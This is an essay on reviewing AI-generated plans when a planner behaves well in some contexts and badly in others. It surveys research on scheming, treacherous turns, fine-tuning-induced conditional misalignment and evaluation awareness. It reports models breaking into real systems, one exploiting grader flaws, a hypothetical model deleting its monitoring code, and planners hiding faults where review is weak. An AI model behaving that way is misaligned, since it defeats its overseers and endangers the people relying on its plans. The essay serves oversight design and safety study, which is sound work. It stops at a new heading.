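# Reviewing AI-generated plans when the planner is trustworthy in some contexts and not in others

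## Plan review and the two kinds of planner it usually assumes

Plan review lets people use an AI system for consequential work without letting it act on its own. The AI system, called the planner, writes out a plan. A person, called the reviewer, then accepts, changes or rejects it, often with software to help, before any person or software carries it out. *Osprey* (2025), a framework for running particle accelerators with AI, works this way when operators switch on plan approval. The system generates a complete plan before it calls any tool, and operators can approve, edit or reject single steps before anything in the accelerator changes. Its designers were reacting to agents that reason and act in short cycles, where an early error can spread and people get few natural chances to step in before a costly or irreversible action.

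Plan review is one of several ways a person can oversee an agent. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who use AI agents, found that they set limits beforehand, plan jointly with the agent, watch it live and review its work afterwards. Reviewing the plan lets a person step in before the agent acts. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if an agent does something irreversible before it asks, the person is notified but has no control. It also notes that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong value in one low-level command. According to *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), the quality of review can fall when requests for approval come too often or under time pressure.

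More fundamentally, a reviewer may be unable to tell a good plan from a bad one by reading it. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, illustrate this with chess, where anyone can see whether a program won but no human can reliably say whether a particular move by a superhuman program was a mistake. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes the related point that reviewing only the outputs of present-day agents does not reliably reveal how often or in what patterns they err. So reviewers rely on indirect evidence. They check a few steps, ask for a second plan to compare, or look at how earlier plans turned out. How much that evidence is worth depends on the kind of planner, and people who design reviews have mostly assumed one of two kinds.

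### The open agency model

Human organisations have long separated planning, deciding and doing. In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), Eric Drexler proposed the same separation for advanced AI, as an alternative to a single agent that holds its goals and plans internally, possibly in a form nobody can read, and then acts on them. Under this proposal, generative models produce many different plans on request, and people discard most of them. Other models criticise and compare the plans, and people use that advice to choose among them. Separate systems then carry out the chosen plan in bounded steps, with a schedule and a budget, and others monitor the results. Drexler allows that very capable models could fill any or all of these roles.

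The aim is to tolerate faults. A plan that another system must execute has to be explicit, so people can inspect it, and a bad plan does no damage if someone discards it. Drexler's later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* bases trust on the structure as a whole, without requiring a guarantee that every component is reliable.

This works only if somebody recognises the bad proposal. In his January 2025 essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler proposes using many critics with different histories and opposed objectives, any one of which might expose a deceptive answer. He lists similarity between systems among the conditions that make collusion easier. A hospital that buys one planner and assigns one reviewer has very little of this diversity, so it matters much more if that reviewer makes a wrong assumption about the planner.

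### An example: moving a hospital's records

Suppose a hospital has to move its patient records to new servers. It asks an AI system for a plan, which someone on the IT staff reviews. A sound plan would be to back up the records, restore a sample of them from the backup to check that staff can recover the records, copy the data to the new servers, compare the old and new copies, switch the wards over, and finally wipe the old servers.

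The bad plan is nearly identical, but it leaves out the trial restore while its summary still lists the backup as complete. Nobody will notice the omission if the copying goes well, but if it goes badly, the hospital may discover that its backup is unreadable only after the old servers are gone. A "bad plan" here means a plan with a serious fault that serves something other than what the reviewer wants, whether or not the planner intended the fault. In this case, the fault helps the job appear finished on time.

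The hospital might ask for the plan in any of three contexts:

- Routine work. The move is one of many maintenance jobs, and a delay of a day would bother nobody.
- A hard deadline. The lease on the old server room ends on Sunday at midnight, and the instructions require the job to be complete by then.
- A task described as a simulation. The instructions call the servers a test environment with invented patients. Perhaps staff wrote that sentence for a rehearsal and forgot to delete it when they reused the instructions for the real move.

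The reviewer wants the trial restore in the plan in all three.

### Some terms for language models

The planners discussed here are large language models or systems built around them. The context is everything the planner receives or can infer when it writes a plan: the task and its wording, the role, the tools, the deadline, and any sign that someone is testing or watching. A disposition is a tendency to produce plans of a certain kind in a given context. The word describes behaviour and leaves open whether the model wants anything.

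A language model generates text in small pieces. It assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. The hospital's planner may therefore include the trial restore on one run and omit it on the next, even if the context is the same. Fluri and colleagues note that repeated calls to a randomised model can give contradictory answers.

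Many models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. A reviewer can sometimes learn from it why a step disappeared from the plan, though it may not record everything that shaped the plan.

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a chosen set of examples, and it can change the model's dispositions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A grader that checks only whether the migration finished on time will score the bad hospital plan at least as high as the sound one.

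### The fallible planner and the adversarial planner

The distinction between accident and malice is older than language models. LibreTexts' *Introduction to Secure Systems*, a textbook chapter, first covers unintentional errors, caused by user slips or hardware failures, and then adversaries who break into systems on purpose. In *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), Ross Anderson and Roger Needham compare ordinary engineering to programming Murphy's computer, where whatever can go wrong eventually does. They compare designing security protocols to programming Satan's computer, which gives answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

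One of their cases shows why the difference matters for checking. A large British bank stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the magnetic strip of the cash card so its machines could work offline at night. Nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card encoder wrote other people's account numbers onto his own card and withdrew their money with his own PIN. Accidental damage to a card would almost never have produced that combination, so the bank could have watched ordinary failures for a long time without discovering the flaw.

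A fallible planner is a Murphy's computer. It makes mistakes, some of them serious, but where they occur doesn't depend on what the reviewer will check. Say the hospital keeps a list of forty safeguards that any migration needs, and the reviewer checks the plan against ten of them, picked at random. The reviewer needs the list because reading the plan alone doesn't show which steps are missing. If one safeguard is missing, the reviewer has a one in four chance of finding the gap. Over many plans, the reviewer finds about a quarter of such faults and can estimate the total. Finding three suggests that about twelve plans are faulty. A second reviewer also helps. If two reviewers each miss 30% of faults, and their misses are independent, both miss the same fault only 9% of the time.

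This arithmetic changes when the planner is adversarial, meaning that it chooses its faults to pass review. If it can predict which ten safeguards the reviewer will check, it will omit one of the other thirty, and the chance of finding the omission drops from a quarter to zero. Drawing the ten at random after the planner has finished restores the one-in-four chance for a plain omission, but does little against a disguised one. For example, the plan could contain a step titled "verify backup" that only confirms that the backup file exists, which a hurried reviewer will tick off.

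A clean review is therefore weaker evidence that a plan is sound when the planner is adversarial. As an invented example, suppose that five plans in a hundred are bad and that the review never rejects a sound one. If the faults are accidental and the review catches 80% of them, it approves one bad plan along with 95 sound ones, so about 1% of the approved plans are bad. If the planner disguises its faults so well that the same review catches only 10%, about 4.5% of the approved plans are bad, so the clean result has told the reviewer almost nothing beyond the 5% rate they started with. The mechanism is general, because an adversarial planner can partly control the miss rate, which is the chance that review lets a bad plan through.

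Financial auditors work with the same distinction. The IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025) distinguishes fraud from error by intention. It warns that procedures that work for detecting error may not work for fraud, and that the risk of missing fraud is higher, because people conceal it. They forge documents, leave transactions out of the books, or mislead the auditor directly, and collusion can make false evidence look persuasive. The standard also concedes that in matters of judgement, such as accounting estimates, an auditor may find it hard to tell whether a misstatement comes from fraud or error. The hospital's reviewer has much the same difficulty with a plan that allows forty minutes for verifying the backup when the work needs four hours.

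### Two planners, two reviews

Review of a fallible planner should be cooperative. The reviewer reads the most consequential steps closely and samples the rest. The planner's own explanation is useful, because an honest account of why the trial restore is missing will usually expose the mistake. A second plan, even from the same model, can catch a slip that happens only on some runs. A good record also justifies lighter review, because a hundred sound migrations by a fallible planner are evidence that the next will be sound. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to relax approval requirements based on demonstrated performance, while matching human intervention to the risk and reversibility of each action.

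If the planner may be adversarial, the reviewer can no longer rely on most of these aids. The planner's explanation may be meant to mislead, a second plan from the same model may share the fault, and a planner waiting for a better opportunity would also produce a hundred sound migrations. The reviewer has to rely on things the planner cannot influence. Hospital staff would run the trial restore themselves, whatever the plan contained, and the planner would have no access that let it wipe the old servers before staff had the result. A critic from a different developer might read the plan without seeing the planner's explanation. Some researchers go further and treat every capable model they do not trust as if it were always trying to defeat the safeguards and were good at it.

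The stricter review also covers accidents, but applying it everywhere takes more resources, discards honest explanations that would have helped, and adds to the approvals that tire reviewers. Mistaking an adversarial planner for a fallible one is worse when the planner does try to cause harm, because the reviewer will count two matching plans as confirmation when both leave out the same safeguard.

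The line between the two pictures is also less clear than their names suggest. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith compares software written to impress a naive, non-technical supervisor with software written to embezzle money without that supervisor noticing. A weak supervisor can miss the faults in both, yet it matters a great deal which one the company has. The first kind isn't hostile, but it isn't fallible in Murphy's sense either, because its faults are concentrated where the supervisor doesn't look. The hospital's bad plan could easily be of this kind, produced by a planner whose training rewarded it for making jobs look finished.

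The two also respond differently to tests. A model that only pursues a high score will tend to misbehave openly if a tester rewards misbehaviour with a higher score. What Carlsmith calls a schemer, a model that behaves well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later, may pass the same test because revealing itself would put that strategy at too much risk, so passing is weaker evidence about a schemer. Carlsmith also thought models with mixed motives were fairly plausible, and suggested asking whether the mix is enough to produce the behaviour that makes schemers dangerous.

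Both reviews assume that the planner is the same kind of planner in every context, but experiments have found models whose behaviour changes sharply with context. The hospital's planner might, for example, include the trial restore in almost every routine job but omit it from most plans it writes under a hard deadline. A reviewer who thinks of the planner as fallible will rely on its good routine record during the deadline weekend, where that record does not apply. A reviewer who thinks of it as adversarial will be ready for that weekend, but will also treat every routine job as an attack. How should the hospital review a plan when the planner's good record is genuine but comes from a different context?

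## What it means for a planner to be a mixture

People call a planner a mixture in three situations. The reviewer may not know which type of planner the hospital has, the planner's disposition may change with the context, or the planner may write a sound plan on one run and a bad one on the next in the same context. One planner can fit all three descriptions at once, but a clean record means something different under each.

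### What a clean record shows

Suppose a planner is either careful in every context or careless in every context, and the reviewer doesn't know which. Insurers face the same problem with new drivers, and economists call it adverse selection. Say a careless planner leaves the trial restore out of 20% of its plans, a careful one never does, and the reviewer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the planner is careless. Hospital staff then check twenty plans thoroughly and find them all sound. A careless planner would produce twenty sound plans only about 1% of the time, so the chance that this one is careless falls from 10% to roughly 0.1%. Because the planner is equally careful in every context, this conclusion applies to the deadline weekend even if all twenty plans came from routine jobs.

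That inference holds only if the planner behaves the same way everywhere, and a planner with a fixed aim may not. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) uses the term adverse selection for a model that manages people's beliefs about its type to win trust and exploit it later. Such a planner has one type throughout, but its good behaviour in one context doesn't mean it will behave well in another.

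If the planner's disposition changes with the context, the twenty routine plans are evidence only about routine jobs. A planner that omits the trial restore under every hard deadline would have produced the same record. The record is evidence about the deadline weekend only if the reviewer has a separate reason to think the two contexts are alike in whatever affects the plan.

When the variation comes from sampling alone, a record without failures puts an upper limit on the likely failure rate. If a hundred independent runs in one context all give sound plans, the reviewer can be about 95% confident that the failure rate there is below 3%, because a planner with a 3% failure rate would complete a hundred runs without a failure only about 5% of the time. Three hundred runs without a failure would lower the limit to 1%, but no number of runs would lower it to zero.

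A real planner's behavior probably varies with both context and random sampling. *The persona selection model*, an essay by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, argues that language models first learn to imitate many characters, and that later training narrows these to a range of possible assistant characters without settling on one. Which character appears in a given run then depends partly on the context and partly on chance.

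Training itself may also make a planner's motives depend on context. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on what reinforcement learning selects for, argues that a motive active in only a few contexts has to earn reward only in those contexts. It cites a model that Anthropic researchers trained, which exploited flaws in its grading on coding tasks but behaved well in chat. But the essay also argues that narrow habits do badly on unfamiliar tasks, so varied training should favour more general motives. Developers who use only a few grading methods might still end up with a planner that has roughly one habit per method.

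### If-then profiles in people

Psychologists had a similar argument about human character. For much of the twentieth century they looked for traits that would show up in every situation, so that a student who was conscientious in class would be so in the dormitory too. They found low but positive correlations between situations. A common remedy was to average each person's behaviour over many situations and treat the remaining variation as error.

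In *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, Mischel and Shoda (1995) argued that this averaging discards some of the most distinctive information about a person. They proposed describing people by if-then profiles, such as "if an adult warns this child, he becomes aggressive; if another child is friendly to him, he doesn't."

Their main evidence came from a six-week summer camp for children aged 7 to 13. Observers watched each child for 167 hours on average and recorded how he behaved in five situations: when a peer teased or provoked him, an adult warned him, an adult made him sit out, a peer approached him in a friendly way, or an adult praised him. The researchers scored each child relative to the camp's norm for each situation. One child was far more verbally aggressive than the others after a warning from an adult, but less aggressive than average when a peer was friendly.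 Another was most aggressive when a peer was friendly.

To test whether such patterns were more than noise, the researchers compared each child's profile in two separate sets of observations. Noise alone would have given an average correlation of zero. The average correlations were 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly talk. These correlations are modest, but they mean that two children with the same average level of a behavior could need watching at different moments.

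Mischel and Shoda also insisted that the situations must matter to the person. Knowing that someone is being criticised may help predict his behaviour wherever he is, far more than knowing that he is in the dining hall. Similarly, a hospital that files its planner's record under "database work" could be sorting by the wrong feature if deadlines are what change the plans.

The comparison with people is limited because the camp profiles show how a child differs from other children, whereas a reviewer needs to know how often the planner fails in absolute terms. A language model's profile is also easier to measure than a child's, because a reviewer can easily repeat the same warning a hundred times from a fresh start, while a child remembers the last one.

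A model's behavior may depend on features that no person would think of. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues found in *Brittlebench* (2026) that typing errors and stray spaces are enough to lower test scores. The most damaging changes of this sort lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by about six percentage points on average. Irrelevant details may affect people too. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) cites experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so, though critics have questioned the validity of such experiments.

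It is also unclear whether a model has anything like the stable personality that Mischel and Shoda thought lay behind a child's profile. *Beyond Static Personas* (2026) reports that questions on the same topic produce similar activity inside a language model, and interprets this as a sign of human-like consistency. But the researchers labelled the topics first and then looked for whatever best separated them, and questions on one topic share a vocabulary, so this similarity is weak evidence of a disposition. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) examines whether a model's shifts between contexts are a lack of consistency or the kind of adjustment that people also make. A reviewer can measure how the failure rate changes between contexts without answering that question.

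### The failure rate in each context

For a planner, the if-then profile is a set of failure rates, where r(c) is the chance that a plan written in context c is bad. If r(c) is high wherever some feature is present and low elsewhere, that feature is a gate, and the failure is context-gated. In the hospital's case, the gate might be the hard deadline.

To see how much of the trouble comes from gates, score each plan 1 if it is bad and 0 if it is sound. The variance of these scores, which measures how much they spread around their average, splits into two parts:

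average(r) × (1 − average(r)) = average of r(c) × (1 − r(c)) + variance of r(c) across contexts

The proof adds the two terms on the right-hand side. The average of r(c) × (1 − r(c)) equals average(r) minus the average of r(c)². The variance of r(c) equals the average of r(c)² minus average(r)². Adding them cancels the average of r(c)² and leaves average(r) − average(r)², which equals the left-hand side.

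The average of r(c) × (1 − r(c)) measures the variation within contexts, as when the planner gets the same instructions twice and writes one sound plan and one bad one. The variance of r(c) measures the variation between contexts, because some contexts have higher failure rates than others.

Suppose the hospital's jobs come in 1,000 equally likely contexts. In 990 of them the planner almost never writes a bad plan, and in the other 10 it usually does.

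| | Ordinary contexts | Gated contexts | All contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of contexts | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Failure rate r(c) | 0.001 | 0.8 | 0.00899 on average |
| r(c) × (1 − r(c)) | 0.000999 | 0.16 | 0.00259 on average |
| Bad plans expected from one plan per context | 0.99 | 8 | 8.99 |

The planner's average failure rate is 0.9%, but ten contexts in a thousand produce 89% of the bad plans. The total variance in plan failure is 0.00899 × 0.99101, or 0.00891. Of this, 0.00632, or 71%, lies between contexts, and 0.00259 lies within them.

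A reviewer can see the two parts by comparing pairs of plans. If the reviewer picks a context at random and resamples once, meaning they run the planner again on the same context, one plan will be bad and the other sound in about 0.5% of pairs (twice 0.00259). If the reviewer instead picks a new context at random for the second plan, this happens in about 1.8% of pairs (twice 0.00891). The difference is due entirely to the change of context, so resampling in a single context cannot reveal it.

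If the planner failed every time in the ten gated contexts and never anywhere else, two runs on the same context would always agree, so the reviewer would see variation only by changing the context. If it failed 0.9% of the time in every context, changing the context would give the reviewer no extra information. The average failure rate is about the same in both cases.

The average is also hard to learn from a small record. If the hospital draws a hundred jobs at random from these contexts, the chance that all hundred plans are sound is about 41%. The split depends on which contexts the hospital counts. If it measured only the 990 ordinary ones, it would find a failure rate of one in a thousand and no variation between contexts.

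### Measurements of the two parts

Researchers have measured similar splits for exam questions and creative tasks. Romanou and colleagues reworded test questions, or added typing errors and odd spacing, without changing the right answers. These changes accounted for more than 25% of the variance in whether the commercial models they tested answered correctly, and for roughly half in most of the downloadable models. But the researchers ran each version only once, so some of that variation may be sampling noise.

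The split also depends on what one measures. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that prompts explained 36% of the variance in how original the models' ideas were, while repeated sampling explained 11%. For the number of ideas, prompts explained only 4% and sampling 34%. Much of the rest came from the choice of model. A hospital therefore can't assume that figures from another task apply to its own.

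Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at errors one question at a time. They usually ran each model at least thirty times per question to see whether it repeated the same mistake or made scattered ones, and they measured the share of error that came from scatter. With squared error and plans that are either sound or bad, that share is 1 − r(c) in any one context. In the invented example, it is 99.9% in an ordinary context and 20% in a gated one.

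"The Hot Mess of AI" found that errors became more scattered as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, and it predicts that future AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That is somewhat reassuring about failures in general, but a test can reveal consistent failures only in the contexts it includes. The hospital's planner would appear to make only scattered errors on any test that left out its ten gated contexts.

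Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) came closest to measuring r(c) directly, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimated the chance that a query would produce a particular bad behaviour, even when that chance was very small. Much of the risk often came from the few queries with the highest chances, so they used the ten highest chances in a small test to predict the highest in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time.

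This method assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. If the hospital tested only ordinary contexts, its ten highest values would all be 0.001, and it could not infer from them that the rate is 0.8 in other contexts.

### Accidental and strategic gates

r(c) does not include the planner's motive. A schemer that behaves well when watched fails rarely under strong oversight and often under weak oversight, so it fits the same formula, with weak oversight as the gate.

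Now suppose another planner learned its habits from a grader that never checked for trial restores on urgent jobs. If the hospital's staff also review urgent jobs hastily, this planner could have the same failure rate as the schemer in every context, and the reviewer couldn't tell them apart from the curve r(c) alone. They differ in why the gate is where it is. This planner's gate is accidental, a result of gaps in its training, while the schemer's is strategic, placed where misbehaviour serves its aim and is likely to go unnoticed.

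Even when a model responds to monitoring, the cause may not be scheming. The post *extending performative misalignment* discusses experiments that told a model whether someone was monitoring it and gave it a "secret" place to write its thoughts. It argues that such conspicuous details suggest a safety test, and the model then acts like the misaligned AI that the researcher seems to expect.

Another possible cause is something like weakness of will. *The Seeds of Scheming* (Yang, 2025) retested small models on factual questions they had answered correctly. Llama 3.1 8B still got at least 99% right after a rewording or a distracting passage, but only 83% to 88% when the prompt suggested a wrong answer, for example with a remark that many people say the capital of France is London. The test had 132 questions, and Yang describes it as preliminary. It shows that a gate can exist where a hidden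 plan would be a strange explanation, but it doesn't show that more serious failures have the same cause.

The cause matters because it determines which remedy will work. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a hypothetical model that deletes the code that monitors it. If the model was confused, perhaps while trying to make the system faster, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If it meant to escape monitoring, it will find a way around the filter.

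The cause can also affect how many bad plans get through. In the invented example, if review misses 20% of bad plans in every context, about 1.8 bad plans per thousand jobs win approval. If review misses 90% in the ten gated contexts and 20% elsewhere, the figure rises to about 7.4. A schemer would deliberately choose contexts where review is weak, but an accidental gate can also fall in those contexts, so the overlap isn't proof of scheming.

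Researchers who study real cases also struggle to tell ordinary errors from different goals. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collects incidents from public reports, told its automated classifier to assume an ordinary error whenever it was uncertain. The paper still calls the line between poor instruction-following and different goals inherently blurred, though it predicts that incompetence will become a less plausible explanation as models improve. *Why Did My Model Do That?*, by Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, makes the same point about a coding agent that puts a bug in the code that monitors it. The bug looks like clear evidence of scheming, but the agent could simply have made a mistake.

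A reviewer can learn more by changing the oversight and measuring again. If the hospital announces that staff will run every trial restore themselves, a schemer has a reason to move the fault to a step that nobody checks. A planner with an accidental gate has no such reason, but the announcement might still change its plans by mentioning trial restores, so even this test gives only partial evidence.

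Some strategic gates may also be impossible to test. Carlsmith repeats an example from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, in which an AI behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048. Nobody could have staged that context in a test, because the number was far too large for people to factor at the time.

### Context disasters

*Context disaster*, an article from the former online reference site Arbital, which had many articles on AI alignment, is an early statement of this worry. It discusses AI systems that behave well while they are weak and badly once they are powerful, and compares testing to drawing balls from a barrel. Random draws from one barrel support statistical guarantees about later draws from that barrel, but not about draws from a different one. Draws from a similar barrel can still be informative, so the argument for worry has to rest on specific reasons to expect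 a difference.

Arbital gives two main reasons an AI might behave well in some contexts and not in others, and they roughly match accidental and strategic gates. An AI that aims to make people smile may be useful to them while it has few options, then give them heroin once it can, because that has become the best way to achieve the same aim. Alternatively, the AI may work out what behavior its programmers want to see and behave that way until they can no longer stop it, which Arbital calls a treacherous turn.

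The article is mainly about an AI that becomes more capable, perhaps only once and with no chance of correction afterwards. The hospital's planner moves between contexts every week without becoming more capable. The argument about barrels still applies, but the hospital has the advantage that it can go back to each barrel and draw again.

The philosopher John Danaher objected that, on this view, no amount of empirical evidence could rule out a treacherous turn. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote much of Arbital's material on alignment, accepted this only for evidence from the short-term results of an AI's outward behaviour. Suppose a stranger is due to give you a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a deal that would let him steal ten billion from you instead if he is a con man. You would learn nothing by asking him for five-dollar bills on Tuesday, because an altruist and a con man would both hand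 them over. Yudkowsky proposed looking for other evidence, for example by recording the AI's thought processes from before it could have learned to hide them.

The con man passes the test because he can tell Tuesday from Wednesday, but a planner may be worse at telling a rehearsal from a real deadline. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a scheming planner mistakes one deadline rehearsal in ten for a real deadline, and then writes a bad plan 80% of the time. If staff catch every bad plan, each rehearsal has an 8% chance of exposing the planner, and it would get through fifty rehearsals only about 1.5% of the time. Fifty clean rehearsals would then be strong evidence that a planner isn't a schemer of this kind, but they would be no evidence that it isn't one that always recognises a rehearsal.

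## What switches a planner's failures on

The hospital can rehearse a weekend with a deadline only if someone already suspects that deadlines affect the planner. Researchers have found several kinds of conditions that switch failures on, and a reviewer would notice some much sooner than others. Anyone who reads the instructions will see a deadline. They can also see a phrase that happens to resemble part of the planner's training data, but they have no reason to suspect it.

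### Cues left over from training

The best-measured triggers come from fine-tuning. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models also began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. Developers have several remedies for it, and treated models do well on the usual tests. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) examined three of these remedies and found that, after each one, models could still misbehave when a certain cue was present.

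One remedy dilutes the bad examples with harmless ones. To test it, the researchers generated recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. They fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on mixtures in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisoned. Then they asked pairs of questions that differed only in a reference to fish or the sea, and sampled 100 answers to each. These are the rates of misaligned answers, such as harmful advice, for GPT-4o at 20% poisoned recipes:

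| Topic of the question | Ordinary version | Version with a sea cue |
|---|---|---|
| Making a quick buck | 0% | 4.3% (in the maritime industry) |
| A dinner party with historical figures | 0% | 1.4% (a seafood dinner) |
| Feeling bored on a trip | 0% | 8.7% (a fishing trip) |

Without a sea cue, the model gave no misaligned answers to the questions and did as well as the original GPT-4o on a standard test of truthfulness. The cue brought back poisoned recipes and also led to bad answers about money and boredom.

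The effect was much larger with insecure code. This time the harmless examples were ordinary chat conversations, and the cue was an instruction to write the answer inside a snippet of Python code. When 20% of the training examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with the cue, and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time. Without the cue, the rates stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 in every mixture up to 90% insecure code. Cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% lowered GPT-4o's rate with the cue only slightly, from 25.0% to 22.3%.

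This matters for plan review because many systems ask for plans in a structured format that software can execute. A cue like this could appear in every plan the hospital requests but in none of the developer's chat tests.

A second remedy, training the model on good examples after the bad ones, worked better. After training on 10,000 helpful and honest conversations, the GPT-4o model that had learned insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time with the cue. That was still about ten times its rate without the cue. A tester who knew the cue would need about 730 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer.

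The third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour look acceptable or expected, so that the model is less likely to carry it into other settings. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." A harmless instruction to be "maximally truth-seeking" then brought out misaligned answers, although it had no such effect on the original model. In a related experiment, the training examples presented the insecure code as teaching material. When a question came with a similar classroom framing, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. The framing included an assurance that the purpose was legitimate, which hospital staff might well add to their own requests.

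Sometimes an instruction against a behavior triggered it. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, together with an inoculation instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Some of the resulting models later identified themselves as Hitler when told never to adopt any unexpected character. But the results varied widely between training runs, and with a different inoculation instruction, only very similar wording brought the persona back.

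Dubiński and colleagues explain these results by supposing that a model can fit its training examples either by changing how it behaves in general or by learning a behaviour tied to features the examples share. The remedies mostly remove the general change. A reviewer could see any of these cues in the task, but would have to know the training data to recognise it as a cue.

The experiments were small, and most of them trained models on text that other models had written. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own outputs, which is closer to reinforcement learning, the failure rate under the original inoculation instruction fell from 21.6% to 11.6%. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped another model. Commercial planners may therefore have weaker triggers of this kind than the main results suggest.

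### Good habits in the wrong place

A gate can also come from training data with nothing wrong in it. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small open models on advice that was right for its context. One set of 1,000 examples recommended keeping and sharing data in settings such as research, where others need it to reproduce results. On questions about settings such as an app that holds its users' personal data, the share of misaligned answers then rose from 0.2–2.4%, depending on the model, to 11.9–31.2%. Examples of choosing farm animals by sex had a larger effect on questions about gender equality among people, raising the share from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. The results of a third experiment, on physical safety, were less clear because two of the models had often given unsafe answers to begin with.

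A filter for bad training examples would let this data through. General tests wouldn't reveal the problem either, since none of the fine-tuned models exceeded 2% on the standard questions for emergent misalignment. Rewording the test questions reduced the effect but didn't remove it. The researchers traced the effect to the models' internal activity, which was already similar for the two kinds of question before fine-tuning, so adjusting for one also shifted the other. Reducing that similarity during training lowered the misalignment in most cases.

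The hospital's planner could have learned to leave out the trial restore if its developer fine-tuned it on migrations at a software company that could rebuild all its data from source files within an hour. Leaving out the trial restore is sensible there, so every example would pass inspection. The habit becomes dangerous only when the planner is migrating patient records.

Adding general safety examples to the training data didn't reliably help, even when they outnumbered the original data four to one. On the privacy task, 50 sound examples from the affected domain were enough. Putting sound examples in the instructions also removed nearly all the effect in most cases, and a reviewer can do that without retraining the planner. The hospital could attach a few approved plans for moving patient records. A general reminder to pay attention to context was much less dependable, and on some tasks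 it made the answers worse. It is still difficult to know which domains need examples.

### From chat to agentic work

Dubiński and colleagues describe work in which MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found a broader trigger in models trained with reinforcement learning. The models had learned to exploit flaws in their graders and had become misaligned more generally. Safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated the misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent. MacDiarmid and colleagues called this context-dependent misalignment.

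The hospital knows whether its planner is chatting or preparing work with tools, so a reviewer can easily see this gate. But the hospital can't avoid it, because plan review exists for agentic work. A developer's clean results in chat are therefore weak evidence about the planner. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats undiscovered context-dependent misalignment as a separate risk. The company expects little harm from it, but says some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

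### Signs of a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, published new findings on it in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation. The figure doesn't measure how often the model believed it was being tested.

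A test that finds no bad plans is still harder to interpret if the planner often suspects it is being tested. In an invented extreme case, a planner never writes a bad plan when it suspects a test and writes one 20% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, 0.8% of its test plans will be bad, and a hundred test runs have about a 45% chance of producing no bad plans. But if it suspects a test in 30% of real jobs, 14% of its real plans will be bad.

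The distortion comes from the gap between 96% and 30%. If the planner suspected a test as often during real work, the test would give the right failure rate however suspicion affected its plans. A planner could also look worse in tests than in use, if suspicion leads it to act out the misbehaviour it thinks a tester expects.

Researchers don't know which effect dominates. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated audits and scored how strongly any awareness of being tested was connected to the model's actions. In 43% of transcripts, this awareness was tied to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company published almost no estimate of whether those choices made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. According to XenoSpectrum's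 *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK institute disagree on whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they suspected they were being evaluated.

A planner can also mistake real work for a test, as it might if hospital staff forgot to delete the sentence about invented patients. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems after their instructions wrongly described the setting as a simulation without internet access. This mistake may not be the only trigger, since Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

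A reviewer can delete the stray sentence and look for suspicion in the planner's written reasoning. The reviewer will miss any suspicion the planner doesn't write down, but a developer with access to the model's internal activity may detect it.

### Goals, pressure and oversight

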